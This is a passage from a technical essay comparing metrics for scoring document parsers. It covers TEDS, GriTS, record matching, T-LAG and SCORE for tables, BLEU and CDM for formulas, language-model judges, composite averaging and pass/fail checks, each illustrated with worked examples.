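The paper calls the last cost a "similarity", but it must mean a distance, since leaving a cell unchanged should cost nothing. The total is then divided by the size of the larger tree:

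$$\text{TEDS}(T_a,T_b)=1-\frac{\text{EditDist}(T_a,T_b)}{\max(|T_a|,|T_b|)}$$

Here $|T_a|$ and $|T_b|$ are the numbers of nodes in the two trees. Identical tables score 1, and a benchmark's result is the average over all its tables, often multiplied by 100.

### Three changes to the example table

Suppose a model misreads 135 as 185. One character in three is wrong, so the edit costs 1/3 and the score is

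$$1-\frac{1/3}{15}=0.978.$$

Now suppose it reads every figure correctly but swaps "North" and "South". The two words differ in two of their five letters, so each cell costs 0.4 and the pair costs 0.8:

$$1-\frac{0.8}{15}=0.947.$$

The swap costs only about five points, although it makes every revenue figure wrong.

In the third case the model gets all the words and numbers right but doesn't use merged cells. The first header row becomes "Year", "Revenue" and an empty cell, and the second becomes an empty cell, "North" and "South". A reader would barely notice. "Year" and "Revenue" have each lost their span, which costs 2, and the two new empty cells cost another 2. The output's tree has 17 nodes, so the score is

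$$1-\frac{4}{17}=0.765.$$

The harmless change therefore costs more than four times as much as the one that makes all the figures wrong.

These calculations leave out a layer of the tree that Zhong and colleagues describe, where a `thead` node groups the header rows and a `tbody` node groups the rest. With both included, the example has 17 nodes and the three scores are 0.980, 0.953 and 0.789, which leaves their order unchanged.

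The extra layer can also lower the score of a table that looks correct. If the answer key has `thead` and `tbody` and the model omits them, the table looks the same on screen, but two nodes are missing and the score is $1-2/17=0.882$, lower than the score for swapped headings. Pandey, Manchkanti and colleagues (2026), in *PulseBench-Tab*, criticise TEDS for confusing formatting conventions with structural errors. A benchmark can avoid the problem by rewriting both tables with the same set of tags before comparing them, as *Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents* (2025) does. Two benchmarks that both report TEDS may therefore score the same output differently.

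### Why TEDS is lenient about characters

TEDS replaced a measure that listed pairs of neighbouring cells and counted how many pairs the two tables shared. That measure ignored empty cells and required the text of both cells to match exactly. To show these flaws, Zhong and colleagues damaged correct tables in controlled ways. In one table they moved 90% of the cells in the first row down by varying distances and filled the gaps with empty cells. The old measure gave the damaged table 80.3 out of 100, and TEDS gave it 34.9.

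In another table they changed about one character in ten. The old measure fell to 19.1 and TEDS only to 93.2, which they took as a sign that TEDS handles small reading errors better. That is reasonable for tracking the progress of a weak model. However, the table consisted mostly of measurements, and changes such as "10.07" to "1a.07" made many of them useless, so 93 is far too high a score for someone who wants to calculate with the numbers.

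### TEDS-S, the structure-only variant

TEDS-S, as defined in *From Diagnosis to Correction* (2026), applies the same formula but ignores differences in cell text, so it depends only on the rows, the cells and their spans. *Improving Table Structure Recognition with Visual-Alignment Sequential Coordinate Modeling* (2023) proposed it as S-TEDS, and it is also called TEDS-Struct.

On the example table, TEDS-S is 1 for the misread figure, 1 for the swapped headings and 0.765 for the plain header cells. Comparing TEDS-S with TEDS helps diagnose a model's errors. If TEDS is much lower than TEDS-S, the model finds the cells but misreads their contents. If both are low, it gets the grid wrong. But "structure" here means only the shape of the grid, so a table can have a perfect TEDS-S even when every column has the wrong heading.

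### GriTS: comparing grids

Smock, Pesala and Abraham (2022), in *GriTS*, compared tables as grids instead of trees. (All three worked at Microsoft, which sells a document parser, but they tested the metric only on versions of an open research model.) Their method first writes out the full grid and repeats the text of a merged cell in every position it covers. The example table becomes four rows of three cells, with "Year" twice and "Revenue" twice. The program then looks for the selection of rows and columns, kept in their original order, that makes the two grids most alike. The score is

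$$\text{GriTS}=\frac{2\sum_{i,j} f(\tilde{A}_{i,j},\tilde{B}_{i,j})}{|A|+|B|},$$

where $\tilde{A}$ and $\tilde{B}$ are the selected parts of the two grids, $f$ is the similarity of two cells from 0 to 1, and $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of cells in the full grids. There are three versions, which compare the cells' text, their spans or their positions on the page.

Finding the best selection exactly is impractical for large tables, so the program aligns the rows and the columns separately. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the true score. Smock and colleagues trained a model on nearly a million tables and measured both bounds at different stages of training, and the average difference between the bounds was never more than 0.0005.

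GriTS mainly fixes TEDS's unequal treatment of rows and columns. TEDS represents a table as a tree, in which a missing row removes a node for each cell and another for the row itself, while a missing column removes only its cells. A plain table with four rows and four columns has 21 nodes. Losing two rows gives a TEDS of 0.524 and losing two columns gives 0.619, although both remove half the data. GriTS is 0.667 in both cases. Smock and colleagues confirmed the pattern on 44,381 real tables.

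Because GriTS works from the grid, it is also unaffected by tags such as `thead`. The drawback is that it does not measure whether the model marked the header rows as headers, a difference between the two metrics that *PubTables-v2* (2025) points out. Software that looks up values by heading needs to know which rows are headers.

On the example table, the content version of GriTS gives 0.833 for the plain header cells, slightly more than TEDS, because only two of the 12 grid positions have lost their text. It gives 0.933 for the swapped headings, so the harmless change still scores lower than the swap.

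### Record matching: values under their headers

ParseBench scores tables with TableRecordMatch, which compares the records that software would read from the output table with those it would read from the answer key. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues designed this metric because they found that TEDS and GriTS put too much weight on a table's layout and too little on its headers. The metric pairs the records in the two tables as closely as it can. For each pair, it divides the number of headers that have the same value in both records by the number of distinct headers across the two. The score is the sum of these fractions divided by the number of records in whichever table has more.

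If a model misreads 135 as 185, the 2024 record is perfect and the 2025 record has two of its three values right, so the score is $(1+2/3)/2=0.833$. If it swaps the headings, only the year is right in each record, and the score is 0.333. If it moves the whole "South" column, including the heading, to the left of "North", the records don't change and the score is still 1.

Some tables don't fit this scheme, such as those with headers at both the top and the side, or with more header rows lower down. ParseBench's annotators mark these tables, and the benchmark scores them with GriTS alone. It scores all others with the average of the two metrics, called GTRM, so the swapped headings score about 0.63.

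Record matching also ignores the order of rows, which sometimes matters. If a table lists companies from largest to smallest without numbering them, a model could shuffle the list and still get full marks. Cells and headers must match exactly, which can be too strict. If each column's name combines all the header text above it, the version without merged cells scores only 0.5, because its last column is named "South" instead of "Revenue South". In later severity tests by Doulcet and colleagues, GTRM lowered the score for 80% of harmless variations.

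ParseBench also comes from LlamaIndex, whose LlamaParse Agentic narrowly came first on tables, with 90.7 against 89.9 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

### T-LAG: comparing neighbours

PulseBench-Tab scores tables with T-LAG (Table Logical Adjacency Graph). The metric uses the older method of comparing pairs of neighbouring cells, but includes empty cells and gives partial credit for text.

The program lists every pair of cells in which one is directly to the right of the other or directly below it. The example table has 15 such pairs, among them "Year" with "North" to its right and "North" with 120 below it. A pair in the output can match only a pair with the same direction in the answer key. The credit for a match is the similarity of the first cells multiplied by the similarity of the second cells, where

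$$\text{similarity}=\left(1-\frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{longer length}}\right)^7.$$

The seventh power makes the metric very strict. A cell with 90% of its characters right gets a similarity of 0.48, and 185 in place of 135 gets only 0.06. The program finds the one-to-one matching with the most total credit. The final score is twice that credit divided by the total number of pairs in both tables.

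The misread 135 belongs to three pairs, so the example table scores 0.81. Swapping "North" and "South" makes four pairs wrong and gives a score of 0.74. The version without merged cells has 17 pairs, of which 12 match, and scores 0.75, almost the same score as the table in which every figure is wrong.

T-LAG treats an empty cell, a dash and "n/a" as the same thing, which removes one source of unfair penalties. But it doesn't treat different ways of writing the same number as equivalent, so writing "85%" for "85.0%" gets a similarity of just 0.03.

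Pandey and colleagues defend the seventh power by showing that nine systems rank the same with the eighth, ninth and eleventh powers. They test only these stricter settings, although the people most likely to object would want a milder one. They also don't compare the scores with human ratings. Their criticism of GriTS is partly mistaken because they describe its alignment as greedy, meaning that it takes the best match at each step. Smock and colleagues actually use dynamic programming, which finds the best alignment of the rows as a whole and then does the same for the columns.

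Two of the researchers work for Pulse AI, whose parser came first with 0.935, ahead of Gemini 3.1 at 0.816. The researchers published the tables, the scoring code and all the outputs, so outsiders can recalculate the results with another metric.

### SCORE: accepting several readings

Some tables have more than one reasonable transcription. *SCORE* (Li, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an infographic-style table about gamers over 50. The answer key puts each group's name, share and description in three separate cells. Claude Sonnet 3.7 put all three in one cell, with headings and paragraphs inside it. The researchers consider this a valid reading, but it scored only 0.34 on TEDS.

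SCORE converts each table into a list of cells with their row, column and text, and scores the accuracy of the content and its position separately. It tries shifting the table by a few positions and keeps the best result. It also joins the cells of each row or column before comparing them, so that splitting or merging a header affects the scores less. The gamers table got a content accuracy of 0.68, which is better than 0.34 but still low for an output the researchers consider valid.

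The effect on their rankings was small. Alternative readings affected 2 to 5% of pages. On one of their two datasets, allowing for these readings when scoring text raised GPT-5 Mini from 0.888 to 0.896 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.891 to 0.895. They present this reversal as correcting a distorted ranking, but they also say that differences of up to 0.005 between the best systems are negligible in practice.

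Employees of Unstructured, which sells document parsing, wrote the study. All six systems they tested ran on the company's platform, and both datasets are private. One of the employees, Antonio Jimeno Yepes, had also helped to create TEDS, and later worked on ParseBench-2 at LlamaIndex.

### How the metrics compare with human judgment

In *Beyond String Matching*, Horn and Keuper (2026) compared several of these metrics with human ratings. They collected tables from scientific papers posted in December 2025, placed them in artificial PDF pages and ran 21 parsers on the pages. They then chose 518 pairs, each an original table and a parser's version of it, and had three people rate every pair from 0 to 10. The raters judged whether the values, the headers and the links between them were correct, complete and unambiguous, but got no detailed rules for deducting points.

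The raters agreed fairly well. Two raters differed by 1.2 points on average, and each rater's scores had an average correlation of 0.89 with the mean of the other two. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.)

Horn and Keuper also used eight language models as judges. Each judge received both tables as text, listed up to five of the most serious errors, and then gave a score from 0 to 10. The scores were compared with the average human rating using Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, and Spearman correlation, which uses only their rank order.

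| Metric | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| TEDS | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| GriTS, spans | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| GriTS, content | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| SCORE, average of content and position | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Weakest language model judge (Mistral Small) | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B as judge | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 0.94 | 0.89 |

GriTS agreed with the raters barely more than TEDS did, and SCORE agreed slightly less. SCORE's tolerance for different layouts therefore didn't improve its agreement, and Horn and Keuper suspect that this tolerance can also hide real errors. The study doesn't include T-LAG or record matching.

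An example from the paper shows why the older metrics do so poorly. A parser repeated the upper headings instead of merging them, wrote "N/A" for a dash and left formatting codes in some cells. These differences are harmless but require many edits. The parser also turned 1.12 into 112 and −2.8 into 2.8. Only these two errors change the meaning, but TEDS counts each as only a quarter of a node edit.

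The language models' lead over TEDS may be somewhat exaggerated. To help the raters spot small errors in large tables, Horn and Keuper showed them a list of possible differences written by Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this may have raised Claude's own correlation, but argue that the effect must be small because Gemma and Gemini 3 Flash, which did not write any hints, had correlations at most 0.02 lower. But if language models tend to notice the same kinds of errors, the hints could have moved the raters' scores closer to those of all the models. The best judges did agree with one another more closely (0.93 to 0.95) than the raters did (0.81 to 0.91). Repeating the study without hints would settle the question. The lead is large enough that some of it would probably remain.

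The metric also changes how parsers compare. Across all 451 tables, MinerU2.5, GLM-4.5V and Qwen3-VL-235B each had a TEDS of 0.78, but Gemma's average scores for them were 6.5, 8.0 and 8.4 out of 10. Mistral OCR 3 had the highest TEDS, at 0.88, but Gemma placed it fourth, behind two Gemini models and a small specialist parser. Gemma and Gemini are both Google models, so a judge from another company would be a useful check on the top places. All the tables come from scientific papers, so the correlations may differ for financial tables or scans.

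### Which errors each metric exposes

The scores below compare the metrics on the example table. They follow from the published formulas, with the content version of GriTS and without `thead` and `tbody` nodes in the trees. SCORE is missing because its paper explains the cell comparison in words, without a full formula.

| Change to the table | Harm to the reader | TEDS | TEDS-S | GriTS | Record matching | T-LAG |
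|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 misread as 185 | One wrong figure | 0.98 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| "North" and "South" swapped | All figures under the wrong region | 0.95 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| "Year" loses its row span | Headings shift one column | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.65–0.72 |
| Merged headers become plain and empty cells | Almost none | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The two revenue columns change places, headings included | None | 0.72 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.60 |

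The T-LAG score in the third row is a range because it depends on whether the program counts the gap at the end of the second header row as an empty cell.

TEDS gives its two lowest scores to the two changes that do little or no harm, and GriTS gives its lowest to the harmless reordering of columns. Both detect missing rows, columns and cells well, but wrong digits and swapped headings hardly lower their scores. T-LAG is much better at detecting wrong digits, but it also scores reordered columns lowest. Record matching scores reflect the actual harm most closely, and the only clearly wrong score is the 0.50 for plain header cells.

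The differences are larger in long tables. If the example covered 50 years instead of two, swapping the headings would put all 100 revenue figures under the wrong region, but TEDS would be 0.996, GriTS 0.995 and T-LAG 0.985. Record matching would still give 0.33, because every record would have two of its three values wrong. However, a single wrong digit also lowers the record matching score less in a long table, and would leave the 50-year table at 0.993.

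A benchmark that has to rely on formula-based metrics should therefore report a record-based score next to TEDS or GriTS, and should list wrong figures separately. A language model judge is a good addition and is rarely too expensive, since Gemma cost about 18 cents per 1,000 pairs of tables. The benchmark should first check its judge against human ratings on its own kind of tables.

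## Scoring formulas

Edit similarity gave a score of 61 out of 100 to a correct quadratic formula written with `\over`, and 69 to a wrong one that put only the square root over $2a$. Character detection matching (CDM) is designed to avoid such results by comparing images of the formulas instead of their code.

### Comparing the code

Besides edit similarity, two older metrics compare LaTeX code directly. Exact match gives a formula a score of 1 if its code is identical to the answer key and 0 otherwise. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts how many runs of one to four tokens in the output also occur in the answer key, and lowers the score of outputs that are shorter than the answer key.

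All three metrics depend on how the formula is written in LaTeX. `x_a^b` and `x^b_a` print the same thing, and so do `\le` and `\leq`. *Image Over Text* gives the example $(x+y)+z=x+(y+z)$, where the answer key uses `\left(` and `\right)`, commands that adjust the size of the brackets, and the model uses plain brackets. The two formulas look alike on the page, but exact match is 0, BLEU is 0.449, and the edit distance is 0.571, where 0 would be a perfect match. A model that used the answer key's style but misread a $z$ as a 2 scored better on both BLEU and edit distance.

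Many benchmarks reduce the problem by first rewriting the predicted and reference code in a standard form, for instance with superscripts always before subscripts. This never catches every difference, because LaTeX has a huge number of symbols and extension packages add more. Small omissions can change scores a lot. *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* (Alsubhi, Alhusayni and colleagues, 2026) compared formulas token by token. On seven real English pages, standardising the code around matrices raised the score of Microsoft's Azure Document Intelligence from 0.836 to 0.912 and that of the specialist parser GOT-OCR 2.0 from 0.862 to 0.940, although neither system's output had changed.

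Checking whether the output contains a given string has similar faults. *PolyOCR-Venus* (2026) replaced such a check with CDM because the check could accept incomplete formulas and reject correct ones that were written differently.

### How CDM works

CDM compares two formulas in four steps.

1. **Render the formulas and locate the symbols.** The program splits both codes into tokens and prints each token in its own colour, from a palette of 5,832. It then finds the pixels of each colour, which gives the position and size of every symbol.
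2. **Pair the symbols.** The program looks for the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost. A pair costs more if the symbols differ, if they are far apart on the page, or if they come at different points in the code. Tokens that differ but look the same, such as `(` and `\left(`, add only 0.05 where different symbols add 1.
3. **Discard bad pairs.** The program drops any pair whose symbols differ. It then checks positions by looking for a shift and a change of size that carry as many of the answer key's symbols as possible onto their partners. It repeats this several times, so that a formula broken over two lines can still match, and drops the pairs that never fit. This check is meant to distinguish $2^3$ from $3^2$, which contain the same symbols.
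4. **Compute the F1 score.** The surviving pairs are the true positives (TP). Symbols without a partner are false positives (FP) in the output and false negatives (FN) in the answer key.

$$\text{CDM}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Code that doesn't render, for example because a closing command is missing, scores 0.

### The quadratic formula under four metrics

The quadratic formula has 15 symbols, counting the fraction bar. Suppose a model misreads the 4 as a 9. Fourteen pairs survive, the 9 in the output has no partner, and neither does the 4 in the answer key, so

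$$\text{CDM}=\frac{2\times 14}{2\times 14+1+1}=\frac{28}{30}=0.93.$$

For $x^2-3x+2=0$, the misread formula has −9 under the square root and therefore gives no real solutions, instead of 2 and 1.

The table compares this error with the two earlier versions of the formula. The BLEU scores count LaTeX tokens, without any standardising.

| Output | Correct? | Exact match | BLEU | Edit similarity | CDM |
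|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 misread as 9 | No | 0 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Correct formula written with `\over` | Yes | 0 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Only the square root over $2a$ | No | 0 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.80–1 |

BLEU and edit similarity both give the correct formula the lowest score of the three. Standardising the code would probably raise that score, but it would not lower the scores of the wrong formulas.

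The CDM score in the last row depends on the position check. All 15 symbols are present, but $-b\pm$ has moved down from above the fraction bar. If the check rejects those three symbols, the score is 24/30, or 0.80. But the fitting is repeated to allow for line breaks, and this might accept the three symbols as a group that moved together. The wrong formula would then score 1.

Even when CDM works as intended, it weights all symbols equally, so a formula with one misread symbol out of 15 scores about 0.93 even if that error makes it give wrong answers. High averages can therefore hide many errors. The parser in *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) scored 98.5 out of 100 on formulas in OmniDocBench 1.6. If every formula had 15 symbols, a model could reach that average with one misread symbol in more than a fifth of its formulas.

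*Image Over Text* therefore also reports the share of formulas with a CDM score of exactly 1. This stricter measure has the opposite fault of counting trivial errors as failures. Mathpix, a commercial formula reader, had an average CDM score of 0.948 on cropped formulas from recent scientific papers, but only 21% of its formulas scored exactly 1. Many of the others lacked only a comma or full stop at the end.

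### CDM and human preferences

CDM's inventors tested it against human judgment on 1,008 formulas read by Pix2tex, a small open model. They chose the formulas to cover the whole range of CDM scores. Annotators saw the correct formula, the model's version, and its BLEU and CDM scores, without knowing which score was which. They preferred the CDM score in 64% of cases and the BLEU score in 3%, found both good in 32%, and found neither good in 1%. The researchers describe this as 96% consistency with human evaluation.

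That description is generous, because the annotators chose between two scores they were shown, and BLEU was a weak competitor. The result shows that people rarely found the CDM score unreasonable, but not that they would have given a similar score themselves.

A second test is more convincing on the narrower question of whether different ways of writing the same formula get the same score. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite 50 formulas five times each and checked that all 250 versions looked the same as the originals. CDM gave every version a score of 1, while the BLEU scores varied widely.

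The researchers also found cases where CDM fails. It does not distinguish letter styles, so it treats a Gothic "BF" as an upright one, although mathematicians often use different styles for different objects. It also penalised the use of a script E in place of a variant of the Greek epsilon, though the two look nearly the same in print.

### A less favourable study

Before their study of table metrics, Horn and Keuper ran a similar one on formulas, *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs* (December 2025). They collected formulas from Wikipedia and removed duplicates and very simple ones, which left about 319,000. They placed a random selection in 100 artificial one-page PDFs with varied layouts. The pages contain 1,411 formulas inside lines of text and 641 on their own line. Because they generated the pages from LaTeX, the answer key is exact.

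Horn and Keuper collected human ratings for 250 pairs, each an original formula and the version produced by Mistral's parser. Thirty PhD and computer science students each rated 25 pairs from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and equivalence of meaning, so every pair got three ratings. Horn and Keuper then compared the average ratings with the automatic scores.

| Metric | Pearson correlation with human ratings |
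|---|---|
| Edit similarity and BLEU | About 0 |
| CDM | 0.34 |
| Five language model judges | 0.69–0.78 |

GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had the highest correlation, 0.78.

One published example helps explain CDM's low correlation. The parser got one digit wrong in a fraction made of two long numbers. The result scored 0.929 on CDM, which matches 13 correct symbols out of 14. The language model judge gave it 3 out of 10, and the three raters gave it 1, 3 and 9. To most readers, a fraction with a wrong digit is a wrong number. The spread in ratings also shows that people disagree about partly correct formulas, which limits how closely any metric can match their ratings.

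Horn and Keuper also found errors in CDM's matching. It sometimes gave perfect scores to formulas with misplaced superscripts or subscripts, and it sometimes paired symbols with different meanings. CDM can also underrate formulas because it can't process those written in Unicode characters instead of LaTeX, which some parsers often produce.

The figures of 96% and 0.34 from the two studies conflict less than they seem to. The CDM study tested whether people preferred CDM to BLEU, and people can prefer a metric almost every time even if its scores agree only loosely with their ratings. The samples also differed. Pix2tex made errors of every size, and CDM is good at distinguishing a slightly damaged formula from a garbled one. Horn and Keuper focused on difficult cases by leaving out every pair that both CDM and the language model judge had scored as perfect. Including those pairs would probably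 have raised all the correlations, so 0.34 describes CDM's performance on hard cases and understates its agreement with people on ordinary output.

The gap between 0.34 and 0.78 is still large, and both figures come from the same pairs. On this evidence, a language model judge is the better choice for checking whether a formula keeps its meaning. It is also cheap, since matching and scoring more than 2,000 formulas from each of over 20 parsers with GPT-5-mini cost less than $10 in total.

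### What language model judges get wrong

The judges in Horn and Keuper's study sometimes took points off formulas that looked identical to the original, and sometimes missed subtle errors in meaning. CDM rarely penalizes formulas that look identical, which is one reason to report both CDM and the judges' scores.

Judges also seem better at noticing errors than at telling how serious they are. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026) compared a judge with human experts on 186 transcriptions of handwritten student solutions and found that it detected recognition errors very reliably. Doulcet and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 compare pairs of parsed pages. It usually preferred a correct page to one with an error, but when both had errors, it chose the one with the more serious error 29% of the time. It also often favoured one of two pages that differed only in harmless ways. This test covered text, tables,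 charts and forms, with only one page per type of error and a prompt the researchers hadn't refined, so the rate for formulas could be quite different.

A judge that looks for equivalent meaning may accept changes that matter for some purposes. Alsubhi and colleagues tested ten expressions in Arabic notation, which has its own digits and function names. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got the numerical values right in eight of them but sometimes changed Eastern Arabic digits to Western ones. That change is unacceptable for an archive that needs a faithful copy, though it is harmless for calculation.

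Alsubhi and colleagues also report that two parsers scored 0.993 on a real Arabic page although both had replaced an Arabic variable with a Latin letter. The error barely lowered the average because the letter was one of more than a hundred tokens. The researchers recommend separate strict checks on numbers and symbols, which would catch such an error whatever the length of the page.

### How the metric changes the results

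The choice of metric can change how models rank. In *DocTron-Formula*, Zhong, Zeng and colleagues (2025) scored several systems on the same 23,757 formulas with both edit distance, where lower is better, and CDM, where higher is better. Mathpix (0.516) and GPT-4o (0.545) look about equally poor on edit distance, but their CDM scores were 0.949 and 0.783. The general model Qwen2.5-VL did much better than Mathpix on edit distance (0.303) but worse on CDM (0.911).

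An answer key can also favour one system's way of writing LaTeX. On the screenshots among those formulas, *Image Over Text* reports a BLEU score of 0.818 for Mathpix and 0.616 for UniMERNet, a specialist formula model. Under CDM, UniMERNet scores slightly higher than Mathpix, at 0.946 to 0.924. Mathpix drafted the answer key for the screenshots and people then corrected it, so the key kept Mathpix's conventions. This is a plausible explanation for the different rankings, even though some of the researchers who developed CDM also built UniMERNet.

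The metric matters just as much when comparing formulas with running text. For dots.ocr, the specialist parser that did well on full pages in MORE, *dots.ocr* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an edit distance of 0.032 for text and 0.329 for formulas on the English pages of OmniDocBench, and 0.066 and 0.416 on the Chinese pages. The English formula distance is about ten times the text distance, but this may not mean ten times as many errors. No system in the paper's comparison had a formula distance below 0.246 on the English pages, which suggests that different ways of writing the same formula raise the distance substantially even for good systems.

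The paper doesn't give a CDM score, but later papers do. *Unlimited OCR Works* (2026) lists dots.ocr's results on two newer versions of the benchmark. The table shows all distances as similarities out of 100.

| Version of OmniDocBench | Formula metric | Text | Formulas | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, English pages | Edit similarity | 97 | 67 | 30 |
| 1.5 | CDM | 95 | 83 | 12 |
| 1.6 | CDM | 95 | 90 | 5 |

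The newer versions also have more pages and mix English with Chinese, so the rows differ in more than the metric. The scores of 83 and 90 are both CDM, so that rise can't come from the metric. The most likely cause is version 1.6's new method of matching the output to the answer key, since the pages it added were harder. *Falcon Perception* (2026) had noted that the benchmark's matching step penalised some valid formulas. Horn and Keuper report that dots.ocr often writes formulas in Unicode, so some of the remaining gap may come from its output format. Their language model judge gave dots.ocr 9.43 out of 10.

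The test setup can matter more than the metric. *Boosting Document Parsing Efficiency and Performance with Coarse-to-Fine Visual Processing* (2026) cropped 1,050 formulas out of version 1.5, and dots.ocr's CDM score fell to 46 because the model often misidentified the crops as pictures. In MORE, the same model scored 91 on cropped formulas.

A cleaner comparison would apply both metrics to the same output. *LightOnOCR* (2026) provides such a comparison for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model, on the original version of OmniDocBench.

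| Pages | Text: edit similarity | Formulas: edit similarity | Formulas: CDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91 | 61 | 78 |
| Chinese | 86 | 42 | 44 |

Switching to CDM cuts the gap between text and formulas from 30 points to 13 on the English pages, but the gap stays above 40 points on the Chinese pages with either metric. Different spellings of the same formula therefore can't explain the Chinese gap. The model must have misread or left out many of those formulas, or written them in a form the scoring program couldn't match.

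READoc scored formulas only by edit similarity, and GPT-4o-mini's gap there was 37 points. Gemini's English results suggest that scoring with CDM could have made that gap much smaller, but its Chinese results show that a large gap can remain under CDM.

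## Adding up the scores without losing serious errors

CDM and TEDS give each formula and each table its own score. To rank systems, a benchmark has to combine thousands of these scores into one number, and the method it uses determines how much a lost table or a wrong number lowers the final score.

### OmniDocBench's composite score

The composite score of OmniDocBench 1.6 is the mean of three scores. *P2TPO* (2026), a paper on training document parsers, gives it as

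$$\text{Overall}=\frac{100}{3}\left[(1-E_{\text{text}})+S_{\text{CDM}}+S_{\text{TEDS}}\right].$$

Here $E_{\text{text}}$ is the text's edit distance divided by its length, and the other two terms are the formula and table scores, each from 0 to 1. A system that scores 95 out of 100 on text, 90 on formulas and 85 on tables gets 90 overall.

The benchmark also measures reading order, but the composite score leaves it out (*OvisOCR2 Technical Report*, 2026). The scoring program pairs paragraphs by their wording, so a model could return the paragraphs of a two-column page in the wrong order and still get full marks for text.

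Other benchmarks average different sets of scores. *MORE* averages six tasks, including reading order. FinixDocBench, a benchmark of financial documents, averages scores for text, reading order and tables, but not formulas. An overall score of 90 can therefore mean different things on different benchmarks.

Even within one benchmark, models with the same composite score can have different abilities. A model that scores 100 on text, 100 on formulas and 70 on tables averages 90, the same as a model that scores 90 on all three, but it would be a much worse choice for annual reports. On OmniDocBench 1.6, the parser in *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* scored 96.83 and OvisOCR2 scored 96.58. The Xiaomi parser was better at formulas, while OvisOCR2 made fewer text errors and kept the reading order better. On the benchmark of Doulcet and colleagues, the general model GPT-5.6 Terra and the specialist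 Infinity-Parser2 Pro both scored 77.1, but the specialist was 7 points better on tables and 21 points worse on charts.

Averaging over page conditions has a similar effect. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* reports one average over the three versions of its pages, but a different model led on each version.

Small score differences near the top of the scale mean little. LlamaIndex's *OmniDocBench is Saturated, What’s Next for OCR Benchmarks?* argues that further gains may only reflect fixes for edge cases and that using a single answer key lowers the scores of valid alternatives. In one of its examples, LlamaParse wrote a table without merged cells and put the scientific notation in HTML instead of LaTeX, and TEDS fell to 0.63. In another, it returned one table as two and scored 0.38. LlamaIndex chose these examples from its own product, but they are consistent with the weaknesses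 of TEDS described earlier. The top three systems on version 1.6 are less than 0.3 points apart, so a few such tables could change their order.

### How averaging changes the weight of a rare table

A benchmark can average its table scores over all tables, or first within each page and then over the pages that contain tables. OmniDocBench's composite uses page averages for both tables and formulas. Its evaluation program also prints the plain averages over all tables and all formulas, so a paper that uses one of these by mistake reports a different composite for the same output.

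An invented benchmark has 100 pages, all with some prose. Twenty pages have one formula each, and ten others have tables. Nine of those ten have one table each, and the last, a statistical appendix, has eleven. Model A's only mistake is omitting all eleven tables in the appendix, and Model B's only mistake is omitting the other nine tables.

| How the benchmark averages | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
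| Over all 20 tables, then over text, formulas and tables | 82 | 85 |
| Within each page, then over the pages with tables, then over text, formulas and tables | 97 | 70 |
| Over the kinds of content on each page, then over all 100 pages | 99.3–99.7 | 94–97 |

Under OmniDocBench's method (second row), model A leads by 27 points, although it lost more tables. With this method, a table alone on its page is worth 3.3 points of the composite, while a table in the appendix and the prose of a whole page are each worth 0.3 points.

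The third row follows *Dr. DocBench* (2026), a benchmark of difficult documents, which averages the scores each sample has, including reading order, and ignores any kind of content the sample lacks. (The ranges allow for the effect of missing tables on reading order.) Here the 90 pages without tables outweigh the others, and both models look nearly perfect. Scores under this method depend heavily on the mix of documents. On *Dr. DocBench*, Claude scored 96 on its three best subjects (biography, young adult fiction and drama) and 35 on its three worst (reference, design and medicine), so adding more novels would raise its overall score.

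Equal weights for each kind of content have the opposite drawback, because the composite score then depends heavily on a few rare units. MORE has 8,221 text blocks and 94 tables, so if each task score is a plain average over units, one table counts as much as 87 text blocks. That may be preferable for a benchmark about structure, but it makes the composite noisy. MORE reports averages over tasks and over pages side by side, so readers can see how much the choice of average matters.

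None of these methods helps with an error inside a unit. If a model misreads one number in a long table, the table still scores about 99, and later averaging shrinks the loss further.

### Pass/fail checks

*olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025) presented an open parser from the Allen Institute for AI and a benchmark, olmOCR-Bench, that uses pass-or-fail checks instead of similarity scores. Each check tests one fact about a page. *Infinity Parser* (2025) compares the checks to the unit tests programmers write for their code. Rangapur and colleagues count 7,010 checks on 1,403 pages, or about five per page. The checks cover mathematics from arXiv papers, old scans with and without mathematics, tables, multi-column pages, headers and footers, and long passages of small print.

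A table check specifies a cell and what must appear next to it. For the example table of regional revenues, a check might require "South" in the cell directly above 95. A formula check supplies a formula in LaTeX. The program renders it and searches the output for a formula whose symbols have the same relative positions.

Such checks catch several errors that similarity scores nearly miss:

- If a model swaps "North" and "South", the check on 95 fails, while TEDS is still 0.95.
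- If it misreads the 4 in the quadratic formula as a 9, the formula check fails, while CDM is 0.93.
- If it places only the square root over $2a$, the check fails because $-b$ now stands beside the fraction, while CDM may give the formula full marks.

A correct quadratic formula written with `\over` passes, although its edit similarity is only 0.61. A missing table fails every check on that table, whether the page has 300 characters of prose or 3,000.

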